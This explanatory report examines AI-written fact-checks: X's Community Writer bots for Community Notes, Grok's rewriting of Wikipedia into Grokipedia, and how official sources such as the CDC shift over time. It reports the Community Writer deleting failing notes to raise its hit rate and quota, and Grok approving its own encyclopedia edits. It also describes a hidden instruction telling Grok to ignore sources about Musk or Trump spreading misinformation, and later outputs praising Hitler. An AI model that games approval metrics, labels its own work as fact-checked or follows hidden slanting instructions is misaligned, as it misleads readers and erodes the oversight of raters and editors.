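X's AI Note Writer interface lets outside programs collect posts that users have questioned and submit notes on them. A new account first writes unrated practice notes. It can start sending notes to raters once its latest 50 pass three automatic tests. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the claim without adding an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past successful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

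None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A bot that always linked to the council's outdated report on Mill Road bridge could pass all three. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 went on to submit notes to raters and 19 were still active. Of the 33 that never submitted notes to raters, only five failed the ClaimOpinion test. The rest either stopped before writing 50 notes or passed but never published.

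Operators can add their own stricter checks. In *World's First AI Community Note*, outside developer nathanpmyoung describes a bot that opened the link in each draft and checked that the page supported the note, because LLMs often invent links. The developer added much stronger filters after the bot produced too many poor notes.

Once an account can publish, a quota limits how many notes it may submit each day. X sets the quota mainly from the account's hit rate:

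hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes submitted

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

X can also leave out notes that received fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that accounts aren't penalized for writing about obscure posts. X limits an account to two notes a day if raters rejected eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict.

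Success also gives an account access to more posts. A new account sees only the smallest feed, which has about 428 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The largest feed has about 24,000 posts a day and can include a post after just one user asks Grok whether it is true. To see that feed, an account needs, among other things, at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones in the past 90 days. Posts also reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours in the smallest.

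### How the Community Writer works

Suppose someone asks Grok about the Mill Road post and the post enters the largest feed. The Community Writer first estimates how likely the post is to get a helpful note, based on its text, its audience and its author's history with Community Notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, so the system drops posts that few people will see. In June 2026 it kept only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed. If only a few hundred neighbours had seen the Mill Road post, the Community Writer would probably skip it, however wrong the figure was. X turns this step off for the smallest feed, where users have already shown that they want a note.

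Two versions of Grok then research the post separately on the web and X. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, needs only brief ones because X has trained it further on what raters found helpful. Each can decline to write or produce up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each.

The drafts then go through several filters. One is another specially trained Grok model, which predicts whether raters will approve the note. A second compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. A third uses screenshots of the post and the note's sources. If a note says a photo is old, the source must show exactly the same photo. This third filter tests the evidence itself and targets mistakes like the false draft that dated video of a 2025 Boston protest to 2017.

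After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and may delete it once three people have rated it. After one hour, and again after three, the system may rewrite a note that still has no verdict and submit the new version if the change is substantial.

From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, and raters approved about 3,600 of those. X's filters therefore rejected about five in six drafts before any volunteer rater saw them.

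Deleting a failing note saves volunteers from rating it. It also protects the account's quota, because a deleted note counts in the total but not as a rejection. If an account submits 100 notes, of which raters approve 10 and reject 8, its hit rate is 2%, which allows about 6 notes a day. If it deletes those 8 before the rejections become final, its hit rate is 10% and it may submit 50 a day. The code for this is public, but X gives live ratings only to accounts that meet the same 100-note requirement as the largest feed, so newcomers can't use it.

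### Who was writing the notes?

For about a year, outsiders could see that a few AI accounts were writing a great many notes but couldn't easily tell who ran them, because X gives contributors random pseudonyms. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that the most prolific contributor that autumn was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes since 1 September. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the same account wrote the false draft about the Boston protest.

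Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The article, which drew on interviews with current and past X employees, described power over the programme as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". It also quoted Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying that people clearly valued notes from AI writers.

The September paper, its accompanying code and a thread by Baxter showed that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. In June the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026) found in their Indicator article, *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd*, that the Community Writer's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all notes shown.

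X created Community Notes so that users, rather than the company, would decide which posts were misleading. Users still vote on the notes, but X, which once only ran the scoring, now also chooses the posts, instructs the drafting models and sets the filters for more than half of the notes that people read. This doesn't prove that X slants its notes, but X has its own interests to protect, and some of its owner's posts receive notes. Raters could see from a label that AI had written a note, but not that the platform had. Nobody has tested whether knowing this would have changed their votes.

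X replies that the Community Writer follows the same rules as everyone else. According to Miller and colleagues, it runs separately from the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface and faces the same entry tests and quotas. Its code is open source, so outsiders can read its instructions. Above all, Miller and colleagues write, "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X".

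That is a serious answer, since X could have written notes through a private channel and published nothing about it. But outsiders who follow the same rules don't have the same resources. DiResta and Mantzarlis point out that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for X's data, which X's engineers can use for free. One account can submit at most 500 notes a day, or 14,000 in 28 days, so X could submit 40,000 only by running several accounts. Outsiders can run several accounts too, but few could afford 240,000 drafts a month. X also prohibits others from using its interface or content to train a foundation model, which may stop them from building an equivalent of CN Grok.

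X's notes don't seem to be much better than other writers' notes. DiResta and Mantzarlis put their success rate at about 9% when deleted notes are counted, which is similar to other leading bots and lower than some of the most prolific human writers. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, Miller and colleagues found a small advantage over other AI accounts, but they didn't adjust for cost or for which feeds the accounts used. X's large share is therefore probably due more to volume and speed than to quality. When another writer also proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

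### Do raters prefer AI notes?

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes rated either helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were rated helpful (the "verdict success rate").

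In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that raters somewhat preferred AI notes to human ones, but that X displayed fewer of the AI notes. They ran their own note writer on X for three months, using Grok to search and GPT-5-mini to write, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
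| Helpful among notes with a verdict, same period | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Displayed, one AI writer against people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The two comparisons differ partly because they use different posts. AI accounts can write only about posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including those that few people will see or rate. The human average also includes many occasional writers. In June 2026, only 3.5% of active human writers met X's standard for a "top writer". Purnell's first measure therefore compares a few selective automated systems with all human writers.

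The verdict success rate leaves out most notes. Working back from Purnell's percentages, only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes ever got a verdict. The rest include many of the most important political corrections, because the two camps disagree about them. An operator can also raise the rate by deleting notes that are about to fail, although it isn't clear how common this was before April 2026.

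Fewer ratings can explain why AI notes were displayed less often in Li and Bakker's study. On posts with both kinds of note, the human one came first 66.0% of the time, because an AI account must wait until users have questioned a post. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings and the human ones 51. Under the penalty that Laprevotte describes, a note with 22 ratings needs a score of 0.56 before the penalty to reach the 0.40 threshold, while one with 51 needs only 0.47. An AI note could therefore stay hidden even if it were slightly better than a human note that was displayed.

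Li and Bakker tried to remove this effect by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%, so raters did prefer the AI notes, but only slightly.

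The gap between ratings of AI and human notes also varies with raters' politics. On X's scale, where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. For right-leaning raters, the difference was about 0.01. The smaller difference matters more for whether a note is displayed, because X requires support from both sides.

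The raters' reasons, which are more informative than their scores, suggest that they liked the AI notes for their sources and tone rather than because they thought them more accurate. They were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and unbiased language, and when they had complaints, they were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative. In unfavourable or mixed ratings, they marked the note as incorrect 24.0% of the time for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These percentages aren't error rates, because they exclude favourable ratings. Neither study had experts check the notes.

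Raters' most distinctive complaint about the AI notes was that they weren't needed, which they said of 36.6% of AI notes and 25.7% of human ones. Li and Bakker's system sometimes mistook a joke or an opinion for a factual claim, even though they had told it to look out for satire. Purnell also found that needless notes were the most common complaint about AI writers. Human rating is useful here. If a system corrected "Lovely work on the bridge, council. Only 11 cracks!", volunteers would probably say the joke needed no note.

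### The limits of approval

Raters can vote only on the notes that writers submit. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That is surely true of some, but others may never have seen the post, or may have thought it pointless to compete with a note already on display. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note succeeds are far more likely to write again, so an AI that usually submits its note first could discourage new writers. There was no sign of this in Purnell's data, where the number of human notes was roughly stable until March, but the Community Writer has grown a great deal since.

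Volunteers' time is also limited. Miller and colleagues present it as a success that the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes while using only 22% of ratings. On average, each of its notes therefore received about 40% as many ratings as a note by another writer. Much of the saving comes from deleting unsuccessful notes early, and its successful notes still need about ten ratings. But the saving also means that the average AI note receives little human attention.

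In X's Collaborative Notes, contributors can suggest changes to a draft by Grok as well as vote on it, though the system decides which suggestions to adopt. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes from the feature's first three months. The notes generally became more helpful as people gave feedback, and they improved most when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Experienced contributors dominated the feedback. X displayed the notes less often than those written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

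R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform* suggests that X direct raters toward the writers with the best records. That would probably get more notes displayed, but it would also send even more of raters' attention to established AI accounts and make it harder for an unknown contributor with an unusual but accurate correction to get ten ratings.

Another problem is that the system learns from the people who are supposed to check it. X uses past ratings, or the verdicts that came from them, to train the models that choose posts, write drafts, pick the best draft, predict approval and delete failures. This training has made the Community Writer good at what raters reward, such as a neutral tone and a clear source, but it makes the notes more accurate only to the extent that raters notice errors.

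If raters approved a note that relied on the council's outdated report, X would record that false correction as a success, and the next version of CN Grok might learn to rely on such reports more. Approval is the only measure of success in X's evaluation, but it isn't the only thing X optimises for. The Grok 4.20 instructions also require the model to judge whether a post is misleading, and the screenshot filter checks some of the evidence.

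### DiResta's election bot

DiResta found limits to both research done by AI and human approval while building a note writer for the 2026 midterms. The bot looks for note requests about US elections, gathers evidence and uses several models to draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

The first obstacle was finding facts that officials had already published. State and local government websites often block automated programs, as do the social networks where election officials may post their explanations. A person can read an official's Facebook post about a misleading ballot video, but the bot can't use it until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it somewhere the bot can reach. The bot could read posts on X if DiResta paid for access, which DiResta describes as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

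Better access wouldn't help with rumours about something that has just happened, such as a photo of discarded envelopes, because on election day the officials who could explain it are busy running the election. Raters can't supply the missing facts either, unless one of them happens to know them.

The second obstacle was getting accurate notes approved. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that followed the Los Angeles primary of 2 June. Posts claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. The rumour came from a screenshot of the Associated Press results page, taken while the page was updating. The news agency, the governor and law enforcement disputed the allegations of rigging. Contributors, including AI accounts, proposed about fifty notes on the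 claim, but X displayed none because raters didn't agree.

More AI notes wouldn't have helped in Los Angeles, and X's incentives discourage bot operators from submitting them. A bot with no rejections that matched the 6.9% success rate of notes about the 2024 US election could submit about 28 notes a day, while one that matched the 39% rate for notes about scams could submit 500.

The Community Writer has a similar bias toward subjects people agree on. X trains its post-selection model to predict which posts will get a helpful note, and treats dropping a post that never gets one as correct. By that standard, it would have been correct to skip the Los Angeles rumour.

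## What happened when Grok rewrote an encyclopedia?

Volunteers must approve an AI-written note on X before the public sees it, and the note leaves the original post intact. Grokipedia has neither safeguard. Grok writes the articles and decides which reader corrections to accept. Grokipedia is the largest known attempt to replace existing text with an AI's version. It is unusual because Wikipedia, the encyclopedia it reworks, is still online for comparison.

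### The plan

In June 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain Grok on the result. He complained that AI models learn from too much uncorrected garbage. He also asked users to send "divisive facts" for Grok's training, which he described as politically incorrect but true.

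In September, Musk said that Grok judged what was true, half true or missing on a page and then rewrote it, according to Fortune (2025). After Grokipedia launched, he said on a podcast that his team had Grok go through Wikipedia's top million articles to "add, modify and delete", as Tuquero (2025) reported in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* for PolitiFact.

Grok clearly did the rewriting, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether the retraining happened. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of Grokipedia's citations, notes that xAI hasn't disclosed Grok's training data.

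### What Grok changed

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. That was about 12% of the number on English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69% of that site's traffic that month. In *What did Elon change?*, Cornell Tech researchers Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of the Grokipedia articles within three days and compared them with Wikipedia's text from 28 October.

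They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converted each into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure changes to student essays. They then matched each passage with the closest one in the other encyclopedia and scored their similarity. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

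About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this. These articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. The scores don't measure how much text Grok copied, since two passages can be very similar without sharing a sentence. Some articles did copy whole passages, with or without the notice. The one on an Indian power station had no notice and repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical "Commissioned on 1996".

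Grok rewrote the most disputed articles most heavily. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93.1% lacked the notice that Grokipedia puts on articles adapted from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to the Wikipedia versions was 0.73. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States opened with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's defined the subject as an observed left-liberal slant in mainstream news. Articles that Wikipedia rates as its best were also more likely to lack the notice.

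Only the articles with the notice, which Grok had changed little, included a public log of its changes to the Wikipedia text. Readers therefore couldn't check Grok's edits to the articles it had changed a lot.

Source quality fell too:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
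| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites in the upper range of an independent reliability score | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows measure Grokipedia against Wikipedia's own rules, which is unfair to a project that set out to reject them. The last row uses ratings from outside Wikipedia, and its result is in the same direction. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

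Some of Grokipedia's sources are bad by almost anyone's standard. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. It also linked to 1,050 conversations between X users and Grok. One of these, cited as a source for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking Grok to dig up some dirt on him. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of the dirt was speculative.

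These figures describe the first version. Grokipedia has since grown to more than six million articles, and according to *Epistemic Substitution* its newer versions seem to rely less on Wikipedia's text.

### How it writes about politicians

In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Wikipedia's sentence about this reports only that he signed it, while Grokipedia's begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested whether this was typical. They used a model to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

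In February 2026, Grokipedia's articles leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats. Koch and Posztos repeated the test in November, after Grokipedia appeared to have rewritten many of its articles, and got nearly the same averages.

They then compared the shift with how conservatively 1,022 politicians had voted in Congress, on a scale that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The best-fitting line was

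shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × (voting score)

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party, but the stretch is uneven. On their fitted line, a politician with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while one with a score of −0.5 moves only 0.05 to the left. Anyone to the right of about −0.3, including many moderate Democrats, moves right.

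The researchers found no sign that Musk's allies got special treatment. The shift for Republicans was 0.172 in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 and 0.156 in similarly contested races without its money, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The method can't distinguish between taking a politician's side and describing the politician's views at greater length. It also measures how much the biographies differ from Wikipedia's, not how accurate they are. The same thing might happen if another company's LLM wrote the biographies.

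In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four LLMs, including Grok, to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about members of governments around the world. Together, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. These percentages mean little, because Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. But all four rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though Grok did so by the smallest margin.

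The test used the definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed that definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings did not change.

### "Fact-checked by Grok"

Many Grokipedia articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". A reader could take this for an independent check, but Grok also wrote the articles.

Several people have looked up their own entries and found errors. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that the entry on Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, named the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor in his Cambridge professorship. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry that falsely accused her research team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election.

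Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, has two entries in Grokipedia. One merges him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002, so the journalist appears to have managed the Chicago White Sox before winning a Pulitzer Prize. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports finding 32 errors in the other entry, which was 5,600 words long. Wikipedia's entry on him was 700 words long and had no mistakes.

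Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up. Similarly, in *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a fierce critic of the site, traced several inaccuracies in the first version to bad sources, which Grok had relied on even when other sources contradicted them. Checking a claim against its source doesn't catch such errors, because the source supports the claim.

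In other cases, checking the cited source would have caught the problem. Tuquero found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs.

All of these examples come from people who went looking for mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate Grokipedia's error rate. Its critics can make mistakes too. PolitiFact's article originally said Grokipedia was wrong about when the Nobel Prize in Physics is presented. Grokipedia was right, and PolitiFact withdrew the claim in a dated correction that readers can still see.

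### Two ways to fix a mistake

Suppose both encyclopedias had an article saying that Mill Road bridge had 4 cracked beams, and a second inspection then found 11. On Wikipedia, a resident could change the number and cite the new report, and a council employee could change it back. The article's history would show which account made each edit and when, and the two could argue on a public discussion page until other editors settled the matter. Accounts are often pseudonymous, but anyone can look up an account's other edits.

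On Grokipedia, the resident would highlight the figure and submit a suggestion, which Grok would approve or reject. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a median wait of about three minutes in the first months. Before the freeze it describes, Grok accepted 76.5% of suggested factual corrections, so people could fix errors.

By early 2026, however, Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. Some of its decisions were sensible. It rejected its own proposal to add a Fox News spat to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez because the episode was too minor. But on 31 January it suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never appeared in the Epstein files, the US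 government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although the batch published a day earlier had mentioned him several times.

Then the corrections stopped. DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had waited for weeks, so they submitted an easy one, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. It stayed "in review". They then collected 225,496 suggested edits to 34,519 pages and found none that Grok had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none had changed. By August, the backlog had reached 13,002 suggestions, and xAI had announced nothing.

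The log of past decisions had also become unreliable. Each suggestion was linked to a specific passage, and many of those links broke when xAI apparently rewrote the whole encyclopedia on 14 March. The site then changed the status of suggestions it had accepted to "rejected". Nine of ten accepted edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were now listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

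Grokipedia began accepting edits again in late September. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, then checked its pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April and found the wrong head of government on eight. Grokipedia still listed Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister more than two months after Andy Burnham took over. Wikipedia had made that change the day it happened.

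Wikipedia can also be slow to correct errors. In 2005, its biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. A visible edit history helps only if somebody looks at it, and obscure pages have few readers. But outsiders could use the history afterwards to establish when the false claim appeared and how long it lasted. To do the same for Grokipedia, DiResta and Robertson had to piece together archived copies.

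Research that Koch and Posztos cite also found that Wikipedia articles become less biased the more often people revise them. Grokipedia has few people to do this. 13 users made 42.6% of the suggestions from humans.

### Who sets Grok's standard?

xAI hasn't published the instructions behind Grokipedia's articles, and it is unclear how far Musk can influence them, according to CJR. The best evidence of what an operator can do comes from Grok's replies to users, which annotate claims or answer questions and don't replace anyone's words.

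In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X found an instruction for the chatbot to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

In the formal task, the evidence *E(c)* must support the correction. The instruction removed from *E(c)* every document that supported one particular answer, so Grok could clear both men and still be faithful to the evidence it had left. The change required no retraining and applied to everyone who asked.

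In May of that year, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing them. In July the company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed that instruction.

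Musk has also intervened in individual answers. That July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. The New York Times reported this in an analysis of how Musk had reshaped the chatbot. Ranking threats is a value judgement that nobody can check, but Grok gave the new answer as confidently as it would a date or a statistic.

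Users caught the February order because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions. xAI has published those instructions since May, which makes such changes easier to spot. Most chatbot companies were less open at the time. However, Grokipedia's readers can't see the instructions that shaped its articles.

### The case for a rival

Wikipedia needed competition, and some of Musk's complaints about it have support. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that found its articles somewhat more negative in tone about public figures on the right than about those on the left. They also cite an argument that its editors are too often young, white, Western men who draw on sources by similar people. In their own test, the LLMs judged Wikipedia kinder to socially liberal politicians. Some of Grokipedia's rightward shift could therefore be a fair correction, although the false biographies are not.

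Grokipedia also does some things better than Wikipedia. Adair, who would give its prose a D, found that it added context missing from Wikipedia, whose biography of him dwells on trivial events and has no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's summary of the actress Ellen David's career to Wikipedia's single long sentence of film titles. Nineteen of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Even DiResta and Robertson call many of its articles thorough and well structured, and think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could work well with people involved.

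Encyclopedias with a single owner are not new. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sees the project as a return to an older model. Readers trusted Britannica under that model for two centuries, but its editors signed their work, had to defend it, and couldn't rewrite every volume in a day.

The argument from choice works for people who open both encyclopedias and compare them, but many people encounter Grokipedia only through AI systems' answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in such answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Bill Adair hasn't chosen Musk's encyclopedia over Wikipedia, but may still be given its claim that he once managed the White Sox.

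## What happens when a government defines the correct version?

xAI sets Grokipedia's standard itself. Most operators rely on outside authorities instead, and many of those are governments or public bodies. This works well until an authority changes its position or starts correcting claims about itself. The evidence comes from posts that Facebook removed, annotations that Singapore's ministers ordered, and a web page on which a US health agency replaced its own words. None of it measures an AI correcting posts on a government's behalf, so it takes some inference to trace what an automatic system would have told people.

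### Why systems rely on official sources

Operators can build official sources into a system in several ways. IBM's system and MUSE both favour trusted sources, and MUSE's top tier includes the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Facebook kept a list of claims that health authorities had rejected and took down posts that made them.

Following the official version is usually reasonable. The council has sent someone to look at the beams, and the resident who posted about them probably hasn't. Health agencies see disease reports and trial data, and election offices count the ballots. An operator that tried to settle every scientific question itself would probably make more mistakes than one that followed the agencies, and its decisions would be harder to defend. Facebook was right to follow the health authorities in 2020 when it removed posts claiming that drinking bleach cures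 COVID-19.

Relying on one authority also spreads each of its judgments widely. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020) describes how Facebook's software looked for copies of stories that fact-checkers had debunked and labelled those too. In March 2020, about 4,000 articles by fact-checkers led to warnings on about 40 million posts, an average of about 10,000 posts per article. Facebook says that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning didn't view the post. One mistaken article could therefore have kept thousands of posts from most of their readers.

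### The origin of COVID-19

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook expanded the list of claims it removed to include that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines cause autism. On 26 May, 107 days later, it stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made, citing ongoing investigations and the advice of public health experts.

Officials had become less willing to treat the question as closed, though nobody had shown that the claim was true. In March a joint report by the WHO and Chinese scientists had called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general said on the day of its release that every hypothesis remained open. On the day Facebook changed its rule, President Biden announced that US intelligence agencies had 90 days to report on the virus's origin. In both February and June, a note could accurately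 have said that scientists had found no good evidence of engineering but hadn't established where the virus came from.

Facebook's rule was also narrower than many later accounts suggest. It covered the claim that the virus was man-made but not the claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. People often mix the two in one post, and a system matching posts against the list could easily have removed both.

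Official positions on the origin of COVID-19 have since diverged. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information pages with one that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. Two months later, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards spread from animals, though it couldn't rule out a leak. An AI system that followed the White House might now correct a post saying that the virus came from a market animal, while one that followed the WHO would leave it alone.

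### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told readers that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" (quoted in CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). On its old page, *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), it also said that no vaccine ingredient had a known link to autism.

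The new version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, states instead that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC justifies the change under the Data Quality Act, a law on the quality of information that federal agencies publish.

The CDC is right that official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little research on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to accept or reject a link with autism. But the agency uses that gap to cast doubt on a statement about vaccines in general, although it acknowledges on its own page that reviews found strong evidence of no association for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. No amount of research can rule out every possible effect, so if that were required, hardly any statement that one thing doesn't cause another would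 count as evidence-based.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the CDC had cited no new research for the change and that the agency's scientists had been unaware of it. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the CDC that August, said that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., seemed to be going "from evidence-based decision making to decision-based evidence making".

The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. A search system that splits pages into passages could therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it retrieves the heading or the paragraph underneath.

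The CDC revised the page again in July 2026. The agency added a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism, and Cassidy then agreed to support the president's nominee to lead the agency, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The page still cited a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted in May after a reviewer found fundamental flaws. It also still described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based, Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) found in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

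A system that simply followed these authorities would have treated the same posts as follows:

| Post | Standard | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "COVID-19 is man-made" | Facebook's removal list | Removed | Left up |
| "Vaccines cause autism" | CDC's page | "Studies have shown no link" | "Studies have not ruled this out" |
| "Vaccines do not cause autism" | CDC's page | No correction | "This is not an evidence-based claim" |

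A system that promptly followed the authority would have given better answers in May 2021 and worse ones in November 2025. One that ignored official changes would have stayed right about autism but kept removing posts on an open question. No fixed rule about how quickly to follow an authority gets both cases right. The system would have to check whether the new position came with new evidence and whether other expert bodies had changed theirs too. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research again and reaffirmed that it shows no link between vaccines and autism.

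MUSE consults many publishers, so it would probably do better than a system that relies only on the CDC. But it can stop searching after finding two pages that refute a post, and the CDC's page could now be one of the two for a post that says "Vaccines do not cause autism."

Doctors have been able to adjust. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC and some are writing their own guidance. An automatic system would keep relying on the agency until someone at the operator changed its list of sources, and an operator that sells to the US government might hesitate to demote a federal agency.

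### Singapore's correction orders

Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in force since October 2019, any minister can order a correction without first getting a court's approval. The minister can do this if someone communicates a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister believes that acting is in the public interest.

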